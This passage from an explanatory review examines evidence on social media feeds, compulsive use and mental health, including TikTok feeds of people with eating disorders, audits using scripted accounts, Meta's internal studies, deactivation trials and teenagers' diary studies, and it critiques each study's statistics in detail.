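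The JAMA study has the same difficulty. Its data on addictive use and suicidal behaviour both run to the fourth year, so distress could have come first in some children. Weill Cornell Medicine's article about the research, *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time*, acknowledges that the study doesn't prove causation. But in WHO's *Teens, screens and mental health* (2024), the organisation's European director says damaging social media use has been "shown to lead to" depression and anxiety. The school survey that accompanies his statement can't establish that, because each group of pupils answered it only once.

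Experiments can test one causal direction at a time. Christakis describes a trial with 220 college students with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Researchers asked a randomly chosen half to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Those students averaged 78 minutes a day, compared with 189 in the other group, and their fear of missing out fell. The students knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Even so, the result suggests that fear of missing out is partly a consequence of social media use as well as a reason for it.

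Whether depression leads to compulsive use or the reverse matters less for finding people at risk than for deciding how to help them. A depressed person who scrolls compulsively is at risk whichever came first. But if the depression came first and scrolling doesn't worsen it, changing the feed might save her time without improving her mood.

### Needing an app and being unable to stop

Schokkenbroek and colleagues use "functional dependency" to mean reliance on social media to meet needs such as friendship, support or business. A migrant who keeps up with family through Facebook depends on it in this way, but may have no trouble logging off. Psychological dependency, by contrast, covers compulsive use, preoccupation and loss of control. The researchers measured both on scales from 1 to 5 and used the scores to sort people into five profiles.

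| Profile | Share of sample | Functional dependency | Psychological dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dependency pragmatic use | 14.3% | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Functional use | 32.1% | 2.70 | 1.68 |
| Moderate-dependency hedonic use | 31.8% | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| High-dependency social use | 16.4% | 2.90 | 3.27 |
| Very high-dependency multi-motivated use | 5.4% | 3.05 | 4.21 |

Outside the pragmatic group, people relied on social media to a similar degree, with average functional scores between 2.70 and 3.05, but their psychological scores ranged from 1.68 to 4.21. So knowing that someone needs an app reveals little about whether they can stop using it. The two kinds of dependency were correlated at 0.39 across the whole sample. Schokkenbroek and colleagues suggest that they reinforce each other, but a single survey can't show this.

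The most dependent profile contains only 47 people, all recruited through a paid research site, so its 5.4% share of the sample is not an estimate for the general population. Its members were the youngest on average, reported the poorest life circumstances, and were the most likely to name TikTok as their main platform. Exposure to features designed to prolong use did not predict people's profiles, but this is weak evidence against the influence of design because each person answered questions about only two of the thirteen features.

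People who struggle to control their use of a service can still value it. In the Facebook survey, those with problematic use rated their time on the site as 9.1% more valuable than other users did. Cutting off their access would stop use they regret, but it would also take away something they want.

### Why hours are a poor guide

Cheng and colleagues (2019) measured time on Facebook with the company's own records rather than people's estimates. This matters because Facebook (2020) compared survey answers from 49,934 people in 15 countries with its logs and found that people significantly overestimated their use. After matching users on age, gender, number of friends and age of account, Cheng and colleagues found that people with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on the site than those without it, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations.

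The company could identify very few individuals from a gap of that size. If time on the site followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, flagging the heaviest tenth of users would catch about 16% of those with problematic use, and about 95% of those flagged would not have it. Real usage is less symmetrical, so these figures are only rough. Women in the survey also spent 16% more time on Facebook than men, although men were more likely to report a problem.

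Constant online contact is no better a sign of problematic use among teenagers. In the school survey, 36% of respondents were in touch with others online almost all day, and 32% of all respondents did so without having problematic use. The remaining 4% or so made up roughly a third of all problematic users. Problematic users therefore seem to have been in constant contact about as often as everyone else, though rounding makes this comparison approximate.

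People with problematic use differed from other Facebook users more in how they spent their time on the site than in how much time they spent there. They sent 62.7% more messages and had a greater share of their sessions late at night. They spent a 7.7% smaller share of their time on the News Feed, but still about 12% more time on it because their total was higher. The share they spent on videos was no larger. This is evidence against endless scrolling being the main source of problematic use on Facebook, at least in 2018. Facebook hadn't yet introduced Reels, so the finding may not apply to feeds of recommended short videos.

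## What do feeds show to people with mental health conditions?

People with eating disorders seem to spend about as much time on TikTok as other people do, but their feeds contain very different videos. Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that the app delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia nervosa, and 49 healthy controls (*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*).

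The participants downloaded their own records from TikTok and gave them to the researchers, a method called data donation. Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of TikTok, eating disorders and body image in *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, and call this use of individual users' data unique. Most of the other research used methods that can show what is on TikTok but not what appears in a particular person's feed, such as collecting the top videos under a hashtag or choosing clips to show to volunteers.

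Griffiths and colleagues looked for four kinds of video. The kind they call "toxic" resembles pro-anorexia material, which treats the illness as a way of life to aspire to. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, an article by a psychotherapist who used to work in an eating disorders programme, quotes the results:

| Type of video | Difference for people with eating disorders | Multiple of the control group's rate |
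|---|---|---|
| Appearance-oriented | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic eating disorder | +4,343% | 44 |

An increase of 100% doubles a number, so the last figure, an increase of 4,343%, multiplies it by about 44. This is easy to misread. In *Ask the expert* (DeJong, 2026), an interview published by Michigan State University, a clinical researcher says that people with eating disorders receive "over 4,000 times more" eating disorder videos.

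Even a 44-fold difference can involve few videos. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, counted what TikTok delivered in a month to 42 people with eating disorders, apparently the same patients. They received 5,871 videos each on average, of which 39 carried hashtags that promote eating disorders. If the controls had received as many videos in total and such material at one forty-fourth of the rate, they would have seen less than one of these videos a month. This comparison is rough, because the two papers identified the videos differently and their totals don't match. (Dividing 1.03 million videos among 91 people gives about 11,300 each.)

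Exposure also varied widely among the patients. Half of them received 13 or fewer of these videos in the month, or about one every two days, and some received none. In one person's feed they made up 20% of all videos.

It is less clear whether people with the most severe symptoms see the most of these videos. The 2024 study found that people with more severe symptoms had feeds more skewed towards the four types of video. The 2026 study found no such link for videos promoting eating disorders. If the 2024 analysis included the healthy controls, the difference between patients and controls might explain its result. The 2026 analysis was small and had only a 50% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.30.

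### Likes, watch time and the user's own part

The likes of people with eating disorders differed from other people's much less than their feeds did, which suggests that liking these videos doesn't fully explain why they were shown them. In a review of the research, Griffiths and colleagues report that people with eating disorders are "slightly" more likely to engage actively with dieting content but "much" more likely to be shown it. They suggest that the feed responds more to passive signals, such as watch time, than to likes.

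*Ask the expert* goes further, claiming that people are shown the extra videos whether or not they engage with them "in any way". The study can't support that, because people can engage with a dieting clip by watching or replaying it without liking it.

A small difference in watching could produce a large difference in exposure. Suppose, in an invented example, that a system adjusts the odds of showing a dieting clip once a day, multiplying them by

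time spent on each dieting clip / time spent on each other clip

One user spends equally long on both, so the odds stay the same. Another lingers 5% longer on dieting clips. After 30 days, that user's odds have risen by a factor of

1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3

This is about the size of the gap Griffiths and colleagues found for dieting videos. An extra second and a half on a 30-second clip would be enough, and the user might not notice it.

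The same gap could arise without any difference in how people watch dieting clips. The system might have grouped the patients with fans of dieting videos because they shared other tastes. Some patients might also have searched for dieting tips before the month began, and the feed might have kept recommending videos based on those searches. To measure the system's part, researchers would need to know what each person would have received from a feed that ignored their history, or from the same feed if they had behaved differently, and donated records don't contain that information.

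*Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) reports a survey of 230 undergraduates. Those who engaged more with videos about appearance and eating said that such videos made up more of their recommendations, which is consistent with a feedback loop. But the students described their own feeds, and someone preoccupied with their weight may be more likely to notice and remember videos about it. Average screen time was not associated with eating disorder symptoms.

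### Accounts with scripted behaviour

Researchers can control what the user does by running accounts themselves. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts from January 1 to 7, 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, such as "depression help". Each account watched 14 videos from the search results and then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day, without liking or following anything.

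An AI model looked at each recommended video and decided whether it concerned mental health. The accounts then behaved in one of three ways:

- Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for about 32 seconds and other videos for about 7.
- Avoidant accounts did the reverse.
- Passive accounts watched everything for 6 to 8 seconds.

The two kinds of search and three kinds of behaviour made six conditions, with five accounts in each. Jamie and colleagues collected 8,727 videos in total. The table gives averages over the week, including the search results from the first day.

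| Behaviour | First search | Share about mental health | Share labelled potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

Watch time alone filled almost half of a new feed with mental health videos within a week. Because the researchers fixed the behaviour in advance, this is direct evidence of how the system responds, which the donated records could not provide. It also makes the watch-time explanation more plausible for people with eating disorders, although the audit didn't study them.

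The first search had almost no effect on how many mental health videos the engaged accounts received, but it affected which ones. Accounts that first searched for help received about a third fewer potentially harmful videos than accounts whose first search expressed distress. They also received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones. Jamie and colleagues conclude that the intent people express in a search "does not meaningfully shape safety outcomes". That seems too strong given a difference of a third, although the difference is based on five accounts in each condition. They are right, though, that accounts that searched for help still received harmful material alongside professional advice, coping strategies and crisis resources.

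The largest categories of "potentially harmful" videos were misleading self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning videos that dismiss real distress with cheerful slogans. Videos in the suicide and self-harm category appeared slightly less often and made up only part of the 27% of the feed classed as potentially harmful.

### How far to trust the audit's numbers

A person labelled a random sample of 100 videos to check the AI model. The model had flagged every video that the person considered relevant to mental health, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were relevant. The researchers had told it to include doubtful cases, so the reported shares are too high.

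This matters most for the accounts that avoided the topic. Across all the accounts, the model flagged 25.2% of videos. If 63% of those flags were correct, about 16% of all videos concerned mental health and about 9% were false alarms. The false alarms came from the 84% of videos on other subjects, so the model wrongly flagged

9.3 / 84.1 ≈ 11% of them

A feed with no mental health videos would therefore appear to contain about 11% mental health videos. The measured shares for the avoidant accounts were 10.9% and 12.6%. Jamie and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that a single search leaves a "lasting footprint" even if the user then avoids the topic, but classification errors could account for nearly all of both figures. The audit had no baseline accounts that had never searched for mental health.

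The same correction lowers the engaged accounts' share from 45% to about 39%, which is still far above the others. Jamie and colleagues argue that comparisons between conditions should mostly hold if the errors are similar in every condition, and they are right about this comparison. The error rate is uncertain because it comes from one person's judgement of 100 videos.

The labels for harmful and supportive videos are less reliable, with F1 scores of only about 0.65 and 0.64. The paper's appendix also reports that about 42% of the videos recommended to engaged accounts were potentially harmful, which contradicts the 18% to 27% in the table. Search results can't explain the gap, because they supplied only about 14 of each account's 294 videos. The lower figures fit the paper's main findings better. Supportive videos outnumbered harmful ones, and the two together made up 45% of the feed, so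 harmful videos could not have made up 42%.

Fresh accounts also limit what the audit can show about real users. A long-time TikTok user's viewing history might include enough other interests to dilute the effect of a few evenings spent watching videos about depression, or it might already be full of such videos. The scripted behaviour was also cruder than a person's. Few people would watch nearly every mental health video for half a minute and leave everything else after seven seconds, and someone trying to avoid the topic could swipe much sooner than the avoidant accounts did. Jamie and colleagues also cite research that found earlier TikTok audits hard to reproduce and their findings valid only for a short time.

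Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, built software that deliberately steers a feed towards a chosen kind of content. The software scores each clip from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches a topic and from 0 to 1 for how negative its tone is. If the goal is negative content about mental health, the target is (1, 1), and the reward for each new clip is

Reward = 1 − (distance from the target) / √2

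Here √2 is the greatest possible distance. A clip that scores 0.6 for topic and 0.8 for negativity is 0.447 from the target, so its reward is 0.68. The software tries actions such as liking, watching and skipping, and learns which lead to higher rewards. Le and colleagues used this method to get TikTok to show twice as much negative mental health content as in a control run.

AutoLike could help a regulator find out how easily a feed can be pushed towards harmful material, and whether skipping is enough to get away from it. It doesn't measure how often people with depression are shown such material, because the software seeks it out more consistently than most people would. Negative content also isn't necessarily harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a creator talks about how hard it is to recover from an eating disorder without support from family and friends.

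### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal document from Meta, which owns Instagram. Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using the app. They then examined a sample of the posts those teenagers had seen over three months.

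"Eating disorder adjacent" posts included prominent displays of the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements about body types, and content about disordered eating or negative body image. They made up 10.5% of the posts seen by 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers, according to 段智恆, who covered the Reuters story in Chinese for the news site cnyes. Posts that Meta classed as mature themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up 27% of what the first group saw, almost twice the share among their peers.

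Because Meta examined the posts themselves, the comparison doesn't depend on teenagers' memories of their feeds. But it is even worse than the TikTok study at separating the system's role from the user's. An eating disorder can begin before a person uses an app, whereas Meta grouped teenagers by how they said they felt after using Instagram. Suppose a girl's feed is full of gym photos only because her friends post them. If the photos make her feel bad, Meta counts her in the first group and she raises its average, even though her insecurity didn't influence what Instagram showed her.

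Meta's researchers cautioned that they had found only a correlation, and that some teenagers might have been looking for this material. The posts didn't break Instagram's rules, so better enforcement would not have removed them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the study reflected the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making the app safer.

### Watching what one would rather not see

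Interviews help explain why people keep receiving videos they dislike. *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 17 women in the UK, aged 18 to 25, who had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating. Many described watching one unhelpful video and then getting more and more of them. Some felt a strong urge to watch such videos despite finding them unhelpful, which the researchers call "morbid curiosity".

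A system that learns from watch time would count morbid curiosity as interest. One woman said she could try pressing "not interested", but that the app sometimes seemed to work against her.

The videos that these women found unhelpful included "What I Eat in a Day" videos, before-and-after pictures of weight gain, and fitness content from accounts that were supposedly about recovery. Most of the unhelpful videos did not openly encourage starvation. Griffiths and colleagues similarly note in their review that interviewees describe a great deal of mainstream dieting and appearance content. A filter that removed only pro-anorexia videos would leave most of this content in place.

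Interviews can't establish how common these experiences are. Parnell and colleagues interviewed 30 people recruited through two eating disorder charities and analysed the interviews with the 17 who explicitly discussed TikTok's effects on their mental health. The women also couldn't see why the app had chosen a video. They might remember a video that seemed to start a run of unhelpful clips and forget similar ones that didn't.

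### Recovery content and community

The same feeds also provide support. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 UK adults with current or past eating disorders. They complained of repetitive weight-loss videos and persistent dieting advertisements. Yet many used TikTok and Instagram to find practical recovery advice, body-positive messages and encouragement to be kinder to themselves. Some saved posts to look at in difficult moments. They also shaped their feeds by blocking upsetting content, unfollowing accounts and reporting advertisements.

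Parnell and colleagues' interviewees found content most helpful when it showed people with eating disorders living full lives beyond their illness. A friend or therapist may not be able to offer that example. Kruger and colleagues note that access to treatment is limited, and argue that researchers should explore how TikTok could support treatment instead of simply telling patients to quit the app.

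Counting videos also gives a less bleak picture than the 44-fold difference alone. The patients in *Blurring the Boundaries* received an average of 139 recovery videos in a month and 39 that promoted eating disorders. Kruger and colleagues describe an analysis of 200 videos from both pro-recovery and pro-eating-disorder hashtags, in which 62% supported recovery and 29.5% promoted eating disorders.

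However, a recovery label doesn't reliably indicate what a video contains. *Blurring the Boundaries* also examined 250 posts, the top 25 under each of ten recovery hashtags. It found messages that supported recovery in 58.4% of the posts and elements that reinforced eating disorders in 50%. Many posts contained both. Supportive messages might challenge the guilt of eating an extra biscuit, while the harmful elements included calorie counts and descriptions of starvation as euphoric.

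If the 139 recovery videos in patients' feeds were like the 250 posts, about 70 of them would have contained something that reinforced the disorder, more than the 39 videos tagged as promoting it. This estimate is uncertain because the posts came from search results, not patients' feeds, and because the researchers' judgement of what reinforces a disorder is partly subjective.

Patients who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, and it fell to 0.81 when the researchers accounted for the total number of videos each person received.

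One possible reason is that the same people watch videos encouraging recovery and videos encouraging illness, so the embeddings of the two kinds end up close together. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues describe research that fits this explanation, in which the image-sharing site Pinterest recommended material that reinforced eating disorders after users viewed recovery posts. TikTok creators may also contribute to the overlap, since about a quarter of the videos the researchers identified carried hashtags of both kinds, perhaps to reach a larger audience. The TikTok study didn't examine the order in which videos arrived, so it can't show that recovery videos led patients to those encouraging illness.

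People may also need different content at different stages of recovery. The UK eating disorders charity Beat quotes a user who felt well established in recovery but whose feed was still full of recovery posts, some of which mentioned dangerous behaviours. Those posts might once have reassured her that she wasn't alone, but by then she found them upsetting. A user who has recovered may want to see less about the illness altogether, and a system can easily fail to detect this if she still pauses on posts about it.

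### Conditions with little exposure data

Almost all the evidence on the feeds of people with a diagnosis comes from young women with eating disorders, mainly anorexia. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, 39 of the 42 patients were women and the other three did not disclose their gender. Only three of the 42 had bulimia and two had binge eating disorder. The Melbourne team behind these studies planned more TikTok research from August 2025 to August 2026, again only with people diagnosed with an eating disorder (NEDC, *A Study of Tiktok Use*).

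Men are largely missing from this research, although they make up slightly more than half of TikTok's users. *Ask the expert* cites an estimate that over 10% of adolescent boys have clinically significant disordered eating. These boys' feeds might contain fewer videos about thinness and more about muscle. Griffiths and colleagues' review mentions software designed to detect videos that promote "bigorexia", an obsession with not being muscular enough. Keyword-based moderation often misses these videos.

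The January 2026 audit doesn't show what people with depression receive, because it used new accounts and recorded their feeds after a search and a week of scripted watching. People with depression may instead watch comedy to lift their mood, avoid anything about mental health, or leave the app running without paying much attention. Researchers could find out what they receive by collecting donated data from diagnosed patients and controls, as with eating disorders.

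Exposure data is even scarcer for ADHD. Jamie and colleagues gave their AI model seven diagnoses, including bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, as examples of mental health content, but did not include ADHD. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how often ADHD videos appear, and none about what people with ADHD see.

Researchers would also have to decide what to look for. Dieting videos are an obvious concern for someone with anorexia, but videos about ADHD could give someone with ADHD either useful advice or a misleading checklist of symptoms. The videos that cause the most trouble might not mention the condition at all. Someone who struggles with impulse control may find it harder to stop watching a run of short cliffhangers than a video about medication. Researchers could not detect this from hashtags, so they would need to record the order and length of the videos, how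 long each person watched, and when they had meant to stop.

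## Do feeds cause harm, and does the harm fall on particular people?

People with eating disorders receive far more dieting videos than other people, but that doesn't establish that the videos make them more ill. A feed harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and researchers can usually judge that only by comparing groups. Randomised experiments give the most trustworthy comparisons, but they usually take away a whole platform for a few weeks or show people selected videos for one short session. Surveys and diaries cover ordinary use over longer periods, but many things besides social media can affect their results.

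### Paying people to leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published trials of deactivation. The researchers recruited American adults who used one of the two platforms for at least 15 minutes a day, and offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five. Both groups had agreed to quit for a while, so the longer group had less reason to report feeling better just because they were in a study about quitting.

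Participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the previous four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in mood, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| p-value | Below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Adjusted for the study's many other outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Fall in daily use of the platform | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
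| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | No clear change |

These improvements are small, and the one for Instagram did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after adjustment. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. It helped about 22% as much as psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

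Participants who stopped using Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, so the trials compared each platform with whatever replaced it. If every feed lowered mood equally, the trials would show no harm from swapping one for another.

The trials also can't separate the recommender's effects from those of everything else on the platform, such as friends' news, groups and advertisements. A platform can apparently lower mood without recommending anything. Allcott and colleagues describe a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin of Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when it had no news feed. The study found that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Experiments that replace a ranked feed with a chronological one come closer to testing the effect of ranking.

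### Who gained from leaving

On Instagram, the improvement was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. In the other three groups of men and women, it was less than half as large and not clearly different from zero. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger users. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the four Instagram groups really differed was borderline (p = 0.062). The result for young women matches a widespread concern about Instagram, but the result needs to be tested in a trial designed for that purpose.

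Neither trial found a clear difference between heavier and lighter users, or between people who began with better and worse moods. The Facebook trial was large enough for this to count against one simple form of concentrated harm, in which only the unhappier half of users gain from leaving. That half would have to gain 0.12 standard deviations on average to produce the overall average of 0.06. The paper's margins of error imply a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference between the halves, so a gap of 0.12 would have been obvious.

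The trial could still have missed a smaller vulnerable group. If 2% of users would each gain one standard deviation from leaving, and all of them were in the unhappier half, that half's average would rise by only 0.04 standard deviations. The trial could easily have failed to detect a difference that small, even though each of those people would gain far more than the average person does from therapy.

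Earlier experiments give some support to the idea that vulnerable people gain more from cutting back. A trial of 1,637 people, led by two of the same economists, found that leaving Facebook helped people more if their mood was worse at the start. The experiment with bonuses and time limits also found larger gains among people with more symptoms of addiction, but its survey measure included those symptoms, so it doesn't establish that their mood improved more. The people prone to compulsive use may also be different from those prone to low mood.

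The large trials may also have missed many compulsive users. People could take part only if they were willing to stop using the app for $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study. The estimates apply to people whom the payment persuaded to stay off the app, and someone who finds it hard to put down might refuse the offer or log back in.

### Project Mercury

Meta ran another deactivation study, Project Mercury, in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen. It became public through a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other platforms. Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) quotes internal documents reporting that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

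According to the plaintiffs, Meta then stopped further work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. They say staff privately told Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One researcher allegedly wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another compared silence about the results to the tobacco industry's conduct. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

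Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". When Reuters reported the story, the underlying documents were not public and Meta had asked the court to strike them.

The objection about media coverage has some merit, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better after quitting and answer accordingly. The published trials reduced this problem by having both groups quit for a week, but couldn't remove it. The direction of the Mercury result is unsurprising, since the published Facebook trial also found an improvement. But the lawsuit's account gives neither a sample size nor an effect size, so Mercury adds little to what is known about how much harm Facebook does. It matters more as evidence of whether Meta was candid, which is for the court to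 judge.

### Why reviews of the trials disagree

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and concluded that the effect of social media on mental health was not statistically different from zero. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues objected that he had not examined how long each break from social media lasted. They concluded from their reanalysis that cutting back does help.

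*Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a post on the blog Shores of Academia, suggests that the length of a break from social media might matter because of withdrawal. People who quit may, like people who give up a drug, feel worse for the first few days and better after that, so averaging short and long breaks could hide a benefit. A 2025 meta-analysis of trials in which people gave up social media completely, for between one day and nearly a month, counts against this explanation. PsyPost reports that it found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction, and no sign that longer breaks worked better.

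Part of the disagreement comes from trials that are too small. A trial with two equal groups needs about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations, unless it adjusts for people's initial moods to reduce noise. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials with breaks of at least a week, and the largest had 1,955 participants. The trials' estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, with a weighted average of 0.11, and the highest came from a trial of only 140 people. With samples this small, a review's conclusion can depend heavily on which trials and outcomes it includes.

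The trials also leave out most of the people parents and legislators worry about. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 articles covering 5,544 people, all college students or other adults, with an average age of 23. A 13-year-old might respond quite differently to the same restrictions.

### Showing people particular videos

Experiments can test the effects of content directly by showing people selected videos. Griffiths and colleagues describe several in which young women watched pro-anorexia, dieting or appearance-focused videos from TikTok. Afterwards, the women were less satisfied with their bodies, had lower self-esteem and identified more strongly with thin ideals. In an experiment on "fitspiration" videos, which are meant to inspire exercise, viewers' comparisons of their own appearance with that of the people on screen helped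 explain the effect on body image.

This is good evidence that such videos can make young women feel worse for a while, but not that they cause eating disorders. Experiments that measure people straight after watching can't show whether a fall in body satisfaction fades within an hour or builds up over thousands of videos. The researchers also usually choose the videos, whereas a real feed adjusts to each viewer and mixes dieting clips with everything else.

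The same content can affect people in opposite ways. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which teenagers saw strangers' cheerful Instagram posts. Those who tended to compare themselves with others felt worse, and the rest felt better. The average effect across both groups could have been close to zero.

People with eating disorders may be especially susceptible for this reason. In the Melbourne study that used donated TikTok records, patients compared their appearance with that of people on TikTok much more often than healthy controls did. The gap was 0.86 standard deviations, which would put about 80% of patients above the average control if the scores followed a bell curve. Griffiths and colleagues also describe a survey of 78 children and teenagers with eating disorders, in which 59% said TikTok lowered their self-esteem.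 The survey relied on the patients' own explanations, and someone whose illness lowers their self-esteem could mistakenly blame the app.

### Following people over months

Longitudinal studies measure the same people several times, so they could show whether a short-term effect becomes a lasting one. The few that cover TikTok and body image are inconclusive. Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found that changes in their TikTok use did not predict later changes in body image, or vice versa. The study correctly separated changes within each girl from lasting differences between girls, but Griffiths and colleagues call it highly underpowered.

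In a study of 229 people, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.13 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.05, the study would have only about a 12% chance of detecting it, and effects within individuals are usually harder to detect. The null result therefore does not rule out a small effect in either direction.

Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start engaged more with restrictive dieting videos later, and both the symptoms and the engagement rose over time. However, the analysis did not separate change within each student from differences between students. Suppose one student has severe symptoms and watches 20 dieting videos every week, while another has mild symptoms and watches three. Symptoms in week one would then predict viewing in week nine, even though neither student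 had changed. If the pattern does reflect change, it fits disordered eating leading students to the videos at least as well as it fits the videos causing disordered eating.

### An effect for each person

Neither the trials nor these surveys estimate an effect for each individual. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam, including Ine Beyens and Patti Valkenburg, have tried to estimate one by asking teenagers about their mood many times and comparing each teenager mainly with themselves.

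For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) surveyed 63 Dutch teenagers aged 14 and 15 six times a day for a week. The teenagers reported how happy they felt and whether they had used their favourite platforms in the past hour. After passive use, meaning reading or watching without interacting, 46% felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt about the same. Passive use included reading WhatsApp messages, and the study did not cover TikTok, so the figures provide little evidence about how recommended videos affect well-being.

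The differences between teenagers were also less consistent than these percentages suggest. Beyens and colleagues fitted six models, two each for Instagram, WhatsApp and all platforms together. In each pair, one model was based on whether teenagers had used the platforms and the other on how long they had used them. Allowing effects to vary from person to person improved the fit of only two of the six.

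Short, noisy diaries can make teenagers appear to differ in how happy they are after using social media, even when they don't. Each teenager sent about 34 reports, and happiness varied from one report to the next by about a point on a seven-point scale. With so few reports, the gap between a teenager's average happiness after passive social media use and at other times has a standard error of roughly 0.37 points. Even if every teenager were exactly 0.17 points happier after passive use, chance alone would make about 20% of them appear at least 0.14 points less happy.

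Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, reanalysed the data to account for this uncertainty. They treated 0.14 points as the smallest change a person would notice. Only one of the 63 teenagers had an effect clearly larger than this, and it was positive. For the other 62, the data could not establish whether passive use went with more happiness, less happiness or no noticeable difference.

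Their other criticism works in the opposite direction. Beyens and colleagues used a multilevel model, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average, much as regularisation does in a recommender. The estimates for the 63 teenagers had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, but the model's own estimate of the true spread was 0.42. Counting the individual estimates therefore understated how much teenagers differ. To find the share of a wider population with a negative effect, Vuorre and colleagues used the model's mean of 0.17 and spread of 0.42, assuming a bell curve:

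Share below −0.14 = Φ((−0.14 − 0.17) / 0.42) = Φ(−0.74) ≈ 23%

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Passive use and happiness | Beyens and colleagues | Teenagers with a clear result | Estimated share of a wider population (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 10% | 0% | 23% (8% to 39%) |
| No noticeable difference | 44% | 0% | 24% (17% to 37%) |
| Better | 46% | 1.6% | 53% (36% to 69%) |
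| Unclear | Not counted | 98.4% | Does not apply |

The reanalysis therefore strengthens the evidence that teenagers differ, but it also gives more reason to doubt that anyone can tell which of them are worse off. It also assumes a bell curve, which would describe the population poorly if a few people were severely affected and everyone else hardly at all.

### Longer diaries and changing effects

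van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues reduced the noise by collecting far more data. In early 2023, 479 Dutch teenagers aged 14 to 18 completed 44,211 evening diaries over about 100 days. On days with more social media use than usual, 64% tended to be less happy, 11% happier and 24% about the same. An earlier three-week study by the same group had found 28% worse off and 26% better off.

The researchers also combined happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and counted a teenager as worse off overall if at least two of the three were worse on days of heavier use and none was better. About 60% of teenagers were worse off, but the results varied greatly by platform.

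| Platform | Mostly negative | Mostly positive |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 71% | 1% |
| YouTube | 67% | 2% |
| Instagram | 51% | 1% |
| Snapchat | 8% | 46% |
| WhatsApp | 5% | 21% |

The platforms with the worst results rely heavily on recommended content, while Snapchat and WhatsApp are mainly for messaging. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that idealised images, recommendations and features designed to prolong use could explain the difference.

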